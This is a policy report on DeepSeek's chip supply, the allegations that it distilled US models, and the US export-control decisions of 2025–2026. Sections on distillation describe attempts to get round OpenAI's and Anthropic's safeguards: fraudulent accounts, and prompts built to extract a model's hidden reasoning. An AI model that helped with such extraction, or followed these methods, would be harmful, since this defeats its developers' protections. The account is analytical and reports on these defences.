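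SemiAnalysis put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to run them. The $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave for V3 covered only the final run, so the estimate does not refute it, though many readers thought it did. A fleet of 50,000 H800s could have supplied V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours in less than two and a half days, while the actual run took 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek could have used the remaining capacity for experiments and for serving users. A fleet that large would explain how a young company could do the research behind V3, and it would make the story of a tiny, poorly equipped lab false.

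DeepSeek has never published the total number of chips it has. Nvidia responded to the January rumours by calling the computing power behind DeepSeek's models "fully export control compliant".

### The search for banned chips

Shortly after R1's release, US authorities began investigating whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through Singapore, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. Singapore looked suspicious because Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue there in the year to January 2025. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore for central invoicing and that less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped there.

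On 27 February 2025 Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would receive a set of servers. The law minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. The transactions were worth about $390 million, and the servers had gone on to Malaysia, though the minister said he did not know whether that was their final destination. Press reports connected the case to DeepSeek, but the charges did not accuse the company of anything. The case is good evidence that someone was hiding the buyers of AI servers, but weak evidence about who they were.

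On 16 April, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report claiming that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. Washington began to require licences for the H800 in October 2023 and for the H20 only in April 2025. DeepSeek could therefore have legally bought most of the 60,000 chips SemiAnalysis estimated it had, even though nearly all of them were restricted by the time of the report. The committee relied heavily on published estimates, and it wrote to Nvidia at the same time to ask for sales records.

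The University of Virginia researchers reported two days later that they had found no technical evidence of evasion, but they could not confirm DeepSeek's claim of 2,048 H800s either. To test it, they would have had to buy the same chips, rebuild DeepSeek's low-level code and check whether it produced the speedup of about 45 times that they expected. Even that would have shown only that the claim was possible. They thought investigators would learn more from a company's electricity use, materials and staffing.

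V3's designers avoided tensor parallelism, which would have been more attractive on H100s. This gives a little more support to DeepSeek's account that it trained V3 on H800s, though the company could still have used H100s for other work.

In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. The official did not give a number or explain how the government knew. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official's accusation deserves more weight than Wang's remark because officials may have intelligence they cannot publish, but outsiders cannot check it.

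The A100s that DeepSeek said it owned in the peer-reviewed R1 paper, published in September 2025, were High-Flyer's old chips, which DeepSeek's engineers had already described in a paper in August 2024. Some news reports treated the statement as an admission, but the R1 paper revealed nothing illegal.

Later accusations concerned Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, which Nvidia has never been free to sell in China. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to the report, intermediaries had installed the chips in data centres in countries that could buy them, then dismantled the servers and shipped the parts to China. Nvidia called the scheme "farfetched" and said it had received no evidence of it. In February 2026 a Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming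 model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. These reports may matter a great deal for V4, but Blackwells can't explain V3 or R1, because Nvidia was only beginning to ship the chips in quantity when DeepSeek finished training those models.

The Straits Times reported in February 2026 that House investigators had also obtained records of Nvidia giving DeepSeek technical help with R1. Nvidia's engineers would probably not have helped if they had known that DeepSeek was using chips Nvidia could not legally sell it. The help fits the H800 account, but it is weak evidence about any chips that DeepSeek might have hidden from Nvidia.

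### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer collects responses from a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student can learn from the teacher's final answers, its written reasoning, or its judgements about which of several answers is best. The reasoning is especially valuable because it contains steps that a final answer leaves out.

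The original technique also trained the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal all of these probabilities, so outsiders usually have to train on its text alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that people often call this distillation, and that the name has stuck though it is inaccurate.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did when it used R1's outputs to train six other models. The dispute is about training on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI's terms generally prohibit customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, so the allegations mainly concern breaches of contract. No court has ruled on them.

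### OpenAI's claims in 2025

Bloomberg reported in late January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service the previous autumn. On 29 January OpenAI said DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" its models. Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" of this. OpenAI also said it had been working with Microsoft to ban accounts it suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

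OpenAI gave the House committee more detail for its April report, saying that DeepSeek employees had got round its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. This is the most important allegation for R1, because it concerns reasoning and came within three months of R1's release. But OpenAI has not published the logs, the number of requests or their dates. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the activity came early enough to affect R1.

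The University of Virginia researchers thought DeepSeek had probably distilled a strong US model, because it had both motive and opportunity. Teaching a model to answer in ways that people like normally requires realistic prompts and paid human annotators, and a developer can avoid much of that expense by training on the output of a model that already does it well. The researchers could not tell whether DeepSeek had stolen another company's model weights, but thought it unlikely because the files are enormous and there were no secondary signs of theft.

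DeepSeek gave its fullest answer during peer review of the R1 paper. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that V3's base model had learned from web pages that included text generated by those models. This would explain why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which users noticed soon after its release. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said he could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, but that other teams' experiments suggested it would not have needed to.

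### The disclosures of 2026

In a memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free ride" on US companies' work. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached US models through third-party services that hid where requests came from. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also said that over the previous year Chinese developers had moved from collecting models' reasoning towards longer processes that combined synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences. The memo mostly concerned R1's successors.

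Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first public counts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
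| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at the company through the metadata of their requests. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic suggested that DeepSeek was spreading its requests over many accounts to get more of them through and avoid detection. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others asked it to grade answers against a set of criteria, which would let DeepSeek use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Still others asked for inoffensive replies to questions about Chinese politics.

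Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and did not link it to a particular model. Some writers nevertheless used the disclosure to reinterpret China's AI progress in 2024. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, concluded that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Anthropic argued that people were wrong to treat Chinese progress as evidence against export controls, because that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic's figures for MiniMax and Moonshot give this argument some support, but its figure for DeepSeek, the company whose progress had started the debate, gives very little.

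In April, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute testified to the House committee that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1, citing what DeepSeek's own paper says about its use of external data. But the paper describes outside sources such as written problems and web pages, some of which contained OpenAI's text, and does not state that DeepSeek collected that text deliberately.

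The US government made the accusation officially on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled twelve named models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1.

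The only models on that list available before the original R1 were members of the GPT-4 family, which are not reasoning models. The list does not include o1, the model that R1 nearly matched. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 a month after R1, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, later than the period the agencies gave. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek published during 2025, but they did not say so.

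The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek would not have had to pay much for the data itself. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model. At OpenAI's price for o1-preview, $60 per million output tokens, that many tokens would have cost $240,000. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to repeat research that OpenAI had paid for, and no estimate of a training run's cost includes that research.

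### Defences and denials

US companies tightened their defences in the autumn of 2026, mainly to protect their models' hidden reasoning. On 30 September, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an operation that began in July. The operators had manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep private, without breaking into the company's systems. OpenAI identified related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

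OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier answer. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that the company's measures cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and claimed that its system wrongly flagged legitimate use less than 0.1% of the time.

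Both companies measured their own success. OpenAI tested attacks it had thought of, and Anthropic could count only the data collection it detected. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that distillers also buy records of other people's conversations with US models, which limits on suspicious accounts will not stop. The security agencies advised companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful to a competitor.

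The Information reported in October, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, that after Anthropic tightened its defences, DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for their latest models. IBTimes UK noted that nobody had published logs or training data to support this.

If Chinese models fall further behind now that US companies hide their models' reasoning better, that would suggest distillation had been important. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a report that DeepSeek is already struggling with the change. But Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad at about the same time, so either change could explain a slowdown.

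The Chinese government rejected the accusations. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to AP. On 9 September, the commerce ministry called the allegations baseless, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use and accused Washington of double standards, saying US developers had distilled Chinese models.

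The charge of double standards has some basis. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. But Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using theirs this way. Evidence that US companies also distil models doesn't show whether DeepSeek broke those terms.

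### How much of R1 copying could explain

The strongest evidence that R1's reasoning was not mainly copied comes from R1-Zero, which had no worked solutions to imitate during its reinforcement learning. It still came within two points of R1 on the AIME mathematics competition and beat R1 on difficult science questions. So even if DeepSeek secretly took some of R1's worked solutions from an American model, they could hardly have added much to R1's reasoning scores.

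That argument depends on DeepSeek having described R1-Zero's training honestly, but other researchers found the same effect on a small scale. On 25 January 2025 a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on only 8,000 mathematics problems. Its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and its score on a broader set of mathematics problems from 52.4% to 77.2%, according to the Turing Institute researchers. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own work. The team used no worked solutions from a stronger model.

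Timing also limits what DeepSeek could have taken from o1. V3's pre-training data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so to use the full reasoning in R1, DeepSeek would have had to get round OpenAI's safeguards, as OpenAI alleges it did, and train on what it extracted, all in the few months before R1's release.

Copying could have done more for V3's general quality. Its pre-training data included web pages with an unknown amount of text from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek has not published the data. Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it describes as patchy, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold. On science questions, Alibaba models into which DeepSeek had distilled R1 matched models with several times more pre-training compute. On mathematics they matched models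 with hundreds of times more, though Epoch AI warned against relying on such narrow tests. Another open model, Olmo 3, outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers had combined distillation with other improvements.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and, very speculatively, that training o1 took 4 × 10^25. If distillation reduced the computation needed several-fold, it could explain a good part of that tenfold difference. But V3 also activated few parameters for each token, and developers' methods were improving every year, so distillation is only one of several possible explanations. It also can't have reduced the number of operations in V3's final run, which processed the same number of tokens whether people or models wrote them.

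Judging by Anthropic's count, Claude contributed little to R1. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have yielded 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 each. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded roughly 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil R1. Any substantial copying before R1 more likely drew on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has not published a comparable count.

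If DeepSeek copied from US models, it most plausibly did so in the later stages of training, which made R1 follow instructions and hold a conversation. The University of Virginia researchers thought DeepSeek would want to avoid paying for this kind of training. Using another model's outputs could have made it cheaper and faster, but would not explain why R1 nearly matched o1 in mathematics.

OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the dates and volume of the requests it attributes to DeepSeek in 2024. Outsiders could also investigate it with the method the University of Virginia researchers proposed. They would train new models on the outputs of several candidate teacher models, identify the language patterns each teacher passes on, and look for those patterns in R1. Even a clear match would not be conclusive, because a model can pick up the same patterns from ChatGPT's answers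 on public web pages.

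## US policy decisions from January 2025 to mid-2026

Washington began changing its chip policy while questions about DeepSeek's hardware and training data were still unsettled. Within a year the Trump administration cut off sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and agreed to sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing power. It also abandoned Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

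Almost everything the administration did about AI came after R1, so timing alone can't show that R1 caused any of it. Four questions are more useful for judging whether R1 influenced a measure. Were officials already working on it before 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1? Did the official text, or the official responsible, name DeepSeek? Did the measure tighten the controls or loosen them? What other causes did officials or reporters give, such as trade talks, Nvidia's lobbying or competition from Huawei? If a measure was already well advanced before the release, DeepSeek can at most have sped it up.

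### Lutnick's promise and the first talks

Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, appeared before a Senate committee on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's record loss. He said DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and "found their ways around it", and he promised a "very strong" response, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). Delaney (2025) quotes him as adding: "They stole things. They broke in." He also complained that DeepSeek had been able to rely on Meta's open platform, ThePrint reported.

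Lutnick claimed far more than anyone had established, since Nvidia could legally sell the H800s that DeepSeek said it had used. But he was about to take charge of US export controls, and he cited DeepSeek as a reason to strengthen them. No official responsible for a later chip decision has linked it so directly to DeepSeek.

The obvious next step was to restrict the H20, and on 30 January Bloomberg reported that Trump's officials were in very early talks about this (*Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia's China sales*, The Edge Malaysia). The idea dated from Biden's administration, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab News. Lennart Heim of RAND told Reuters that "DeepSeek highlights it" and that senior officials had discussed it for more than half a year. That puts its origin around the middle of 2024, months before V3.

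Biden's officials kept tightening the rules until they left office. Eleven days before R1 came out, Hawkins and Leonard (2025), in *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push*, described the plan that became the AI Diffusion Rule. Trump's team at first seemed likely to go further. In late February, Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that officials wanted allies to match US curbs on chipmaking equipment, which had also been a Biden priority. Some officials were in early talks about lowering the quantity of AI chips that companies could export worldwide without a licence. Within three months, the administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which set those quantities.

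Members of Congress pressed for both measures, citing DeepSeek each time. Warren and Hawley (2025) asked Lutnick to restrict the H20 and to strengthen the Diffusion Rule, which Nvidia wanted him to weaken. They argued that computing power was at least as important for running models as for training them, so access to the H20 would determine how fast China could put AI to military use. On 26 February, Warren repeated both requests "in light of DeepSeek" in a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the nominee to run BIS (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

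Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January 2025, while the administration was preparing tariffs on semiconductors and investigating whether DeepSeek had evaded US export controls, according to Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday*.

### The H20 licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April, the H20 appeared to have avoided new export restrictions. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, cited two people with knowledge of the plan, who said officials had worked on the restrictions for months and could have issued them that week. The White House put the plan on hold after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club that cost $1 million a head. One of the two people said Nvidia had promised new investment in US data centres.

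Any reprieve ended the day that report appeared, when the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

Nvidia (2025) told its investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had not counted memory speed, the H20's main strength. AMD needed a licence for its equivalent, the MI308, and expected charges of up to about $800 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). A Commerce Department spokesperson said the department was acting on Trump's directive to protect national and economic security.

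The government gave Nvidia a narrower reason, the risk that Chinese buyers would put the chips into a supercomputer. US rules already barred exports for Chinese supercomputers above 200 petaflops (200 million billion operations per second) in 32-bit arithmetic. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had probably breached that rule with a cluster of H20s, and DeepSeek with the machine that trained V3. The claim about DeepSeek is doubtful, because the company reported using 2,048 H800s, which reach about 140 petaflops at most. It would have needed roughly 3,000 of them in one place to cross the threshold.

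DeepSeek therefore probably made an existing proposal a higher priority. Without R1, Lutnick would have had less reason to promise action, and members of both parties would have had no famous example to cite. But officials had discussed the measure before R1, and the reason they gave Nvidia also predated the model.

The trade war could instead explain the timing. On 9 April, the day the government notified Nvidia, Trump also raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. Feng and Allyn's sources had assumed that H20 controls would be part of the trade war, although the government did not cite the trade war to Nvidia as a reason.

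The months of public discussion gave Chinese companies time to buy more H20s. They bought $16 billion worth in the first quarter of 2025, according to a report in The Information that Feng and Allyn cite. That exceeds Brookings' estimate of Nvidia's H20 income for all of 2024, so the figure probably counts orders as well as deliveries. BIS was also short of staff after many employees, including its most senior export control expert, left in February. A person familiar with the bureau gave this as one cause of the delay.

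### The AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. Kessler, by then in charge of the bureau, told staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The bureau said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened American companies, stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

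The announcement did not mention DeepSeek. Kharon, a trade and sanctions risk research company, noted that BIS had adopted the industry's criticisms of the rule. Nvidia and other companies had objected to the rule before R1 existed, so R1 can't have started their campaign against it. The date also suited Trump's diplomacy. He arrived in Saudi Arabia on 13 May, and Nvidia announced a large chip sale there the same day. The Diffusion Rule would have set a quota on chips for Saudi Arabia.

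The administration presented the change as a tightening, which was partly true. BIS issued three pieces of guidance alongside the announcement. The first concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS suspected that Huawei had made them with US technology in breach of the controls, so anyone who used them might be breaking US law too. At first BIS wrote that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US rules, but it softened the wording within days. In the second, BIS warned companies about letting Chinese developers train or run models on American chips, and in the third it advised exporters on how to spot buyers who would pass chips on to China. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) that the administration had kept the Diffusion Rule's aims towards China. The firm added that Lutnick and Kessler wanted much larger penalties for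 violations.

But guidance is weaker than a rule. BIS promised a replacement without giving a date, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the old text would stay in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS published a formal notice. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia, apparently legally, and BIS did not issue a rule against this until November 2026.

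### H20 sales resume, July and August 2025

Late on 14 July, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had assured it of licences. Huang had met Trump four days earlier, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. The report described Nvidia's shift from the chief target of US technology controls to their "chief influencer".

Lutnick gave two explanations the next day. He told Reuters that the sales were part of an agreement to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths, metals that US manufacturers need for magnets and much else. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he said, according to Malay Mail (2025). On CNBC he described a commercial strategy of selling China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", and said the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Fortune (2025) judged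 that Chinese pressure had probably played a role, since Beijing had stopped rare-earth exports in retaliation for Trump's tariffs.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the sales on strategic grounds, without the trade deal. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). He also thought that sales in China would make it harder for Huawei to expand abroad (Bloomberg, 2025, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the same reason in August, saying he did not want Huawei to build "a digital Belt and Road", an allusion to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

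None of these explanations depends on DeepSeek, but they resemble Huang's May 2025 argument that bans give the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers.

In a letter of 18 July, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, reminded Lutnick that he had promised in January to stop China from "using our tools to compete with us" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Moolenaar claimed that H20s had "directly enabled" the development of R1. DeepSeek reports training both V3 and R1 on H800s, so H20s more plausibly helped it run R1 for users.

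Moolenaar's better argument was that the H20 looked valuable next to what Chinese factories could make in quantity. Sacks and Lutnick compared it with Nvidia's newest chips, which made it look old. Moolenaar thought Nvidia could produce H20s on a scale that Huawei could not match, so a ban would leave Chinese companies short of chips rather than send them to Huawei.

Lutnick and Moolenaar proposed almost the same policy. Lutnick wanted to sell China chips one step ahead of what it could build, "so they keep buying our chips" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). Moolenaar wanted a limit set slightly above China's current capability, which would rise as Chinese chips improved. They disagreed about whether the H20 was slightly or far better than Huawei's chips. Moolenaar thought it was far better for running models, where memory speed matters most. If he was right, selling the H20 not only kept Chinese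 developers interested in US chips but also gave them much better chips for running models than Huawei's.

About twenty former officials and policy specialists signed a letter asking Trump to keep blocking the H20, a stricter policy than a sliding limit. They called the chip a "potent accelerator" of China's AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). The signatories included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Liza Tobin, who had worked on China policy for both Trump and Biden. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) also urged the Commerce Department to reverse course.

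In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China in exchange for export licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%, and he called the H20 obsolete. No company had paid for US export licences in this way before, and the arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also undermined the administration's security case for restricting the H20 in April, since the payment did not reduce any danger the chip posed. If the chip was harmless, the April restriction had cost Nvidia billions for little benefit.

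### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, nine days after Nvidia's announcement. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, three days after R1's release and four days before the market reacted to it. He had already revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office, so a replacement was coming regardless of R1.

In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations where appropriate. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* quotes the purpose as checking the models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The clause refers to Chinese models in general. The plan also called for better ways of tracking where exported chips end up and for new controls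 on components of chipmaking machines. The administration proposed these stricter measures in the same month that it let H20 sales resume.

CAISI's first published evaluation under the plan, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and none from other Chinese companies. Lutnick said it showed "DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1 probably shaped this part of the policy. Hardly any Americans used Chinese models before 2025, so without R1 the government would have had little reason to hurry to test them for propaganda.

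### The H200, December 2025 to May 2026

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would receive 25% of the proceeds. He said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100, which had needed a licence since 2022. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

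Sacks supported the decision as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market, as he had with the H20. Within days he doubted that it would work, because China was refusing the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. Officials will judge license applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule covers chips up to about the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exporters must certify that the sales will not reduce supply to American customers and identify any remote users of the chips in certain countries, according to Mayer Brown (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States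 must test the chips before export. Chips shipped to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

The testing requirement also helps the US government collect its share of the sales. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import them for testing before it can send them to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips. The government now collects this share as an import tax, which the Constitution allows, and avoids the legal problem of the August arrangement.

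ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warned exporters that merely collecting the information for an application would be expensive. Critics in Congress worried more about how Trump had reached the decision. In a letter to Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee published, senators objected to national security decisions made "at donor dinners at Mar-a-Lago" or at the request of a chief executive who stood to profit. The senators, too, quoted the promise Lutnick made in January 2025.

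BIS tightened the controls slightly on 31 May 2026 with guidance confirming that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips even when its subsidiary buys them for use in another country, according to Quartz (2026). The requirement dated from 2023, but exporters had apparently been unsure whether it covered Chinese AI companies' operations in places such as Malaysia.

### Bills in Congress

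Many members of Congress wanted stricter controls than Trump did, but they passed few of them into law.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill on AI ties with China (January 2025) | Ban US collaboration with China on AI | Sent to committee; no vote in 2025 |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (February 2025) | Ban the app on federal devices | Sent to committee; no vote in 2025 |
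| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to US buyers before selling to China | In the Senate's defence bill in October 2025; dropped from the final version in December |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export control law to rented computing power | The House passed it in January 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875 (December 2025) | Give Congress notice of chip licences for China | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 |

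Only the first two bills were clearly responses to DeepSeek. The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, before DeepSeek released V3. The AI OVERWATCH Act was a response to Trump's decision on the H200. According to Congress Docket, it would require BIS to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence and would rule out general licences. The bill would set thresholds for memory and interconnect bandwidth as well as computing power. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is too low to trigger the computing thresholds, but the bill would still cover it because of its fast memory.

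Congress passed one measure that names DeepSeek. The annual defence act, which Trump signed in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems.

### Bans on DeepSeek's app

Governments restricted the DeepSeek app much faster than they restricted chips. By 31 January 2025, Congress had barred staff from using DeepSeek in its offices (Li, 2025, *US Congress Bans DeepSeek Use in Offices*). Texas banned it from state devices the same day, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The US Navy and NASA told their staff not to use it. Taiwan barred government employees from using it at the end of January, and Australia removed it from government devices a few days later. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app until April.

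The main objection was that DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China, as its privacy policy states. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi quoted the policy in their letter of 29 January, which the House Select Committee on the CCP published. They asked the White House to stop federal agencies from buying systems based on Chinese models, except for research and intelligence work, and to consider keeping such systems out of critical infrastructure. A ban across federal civilian agencies came only in the autumn of 2026.

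The objection about data applies to the app but not necessarily to the model, since someone who runs R1's published weights on an American server sends nothing to China. Censorship and security flaws in the model remain a concern. Banning the app on government phones therefore did little to limit R1's spread among American companies. Many US states and the federal government had already removed TikTok from official devices in 2022 and 2023.

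### Which decisions DeepSeek caused

The table applies the four questions to each decision.

| Decision | Under way before R1? | DeepSeek named? | Effect | Other cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Yes, from about mid-2024 | Not in the notice; Lutnick named it in January | Tighter | Supercomputers; the trade war |
| Diffusion Rule not enforced, May 2025 | Companies' opposition was | No | Looser, with stricter guidance on Huawei and resale | Innovation; foreign relations; Nvidia's lobbying |
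| H20 sales resume, July 2025, with a 15% share in August | No | Only by opponents | Looser | Rare earths; Huawei; Nvidia's lobbying |
| Action Plan's testing of Chinese models, July 2025 | No | Not in the clause; Lutnick named it in September | No change to chip controls | Propaganda and censorship |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | No | Not in the reasons given | Looser | Huawei; jobs and revenue; Nvidia's lobbying |
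| Guidance on Chinese firms abroad, May 2026 | Yes, from 2023 | No | Tighter | Purchases through subsidiaries |
| Bans on the app, from January 2025 | No | Yes | Tighter, on use of the app | Data stored in China |

The bans on the app are the only decisions that clearly would not have happened without DeepSeek. DeepSeek probably hastened the H20 restriction and gave CAISI its first subject. There is no good evidence that it caused any of the loosening of export controls.

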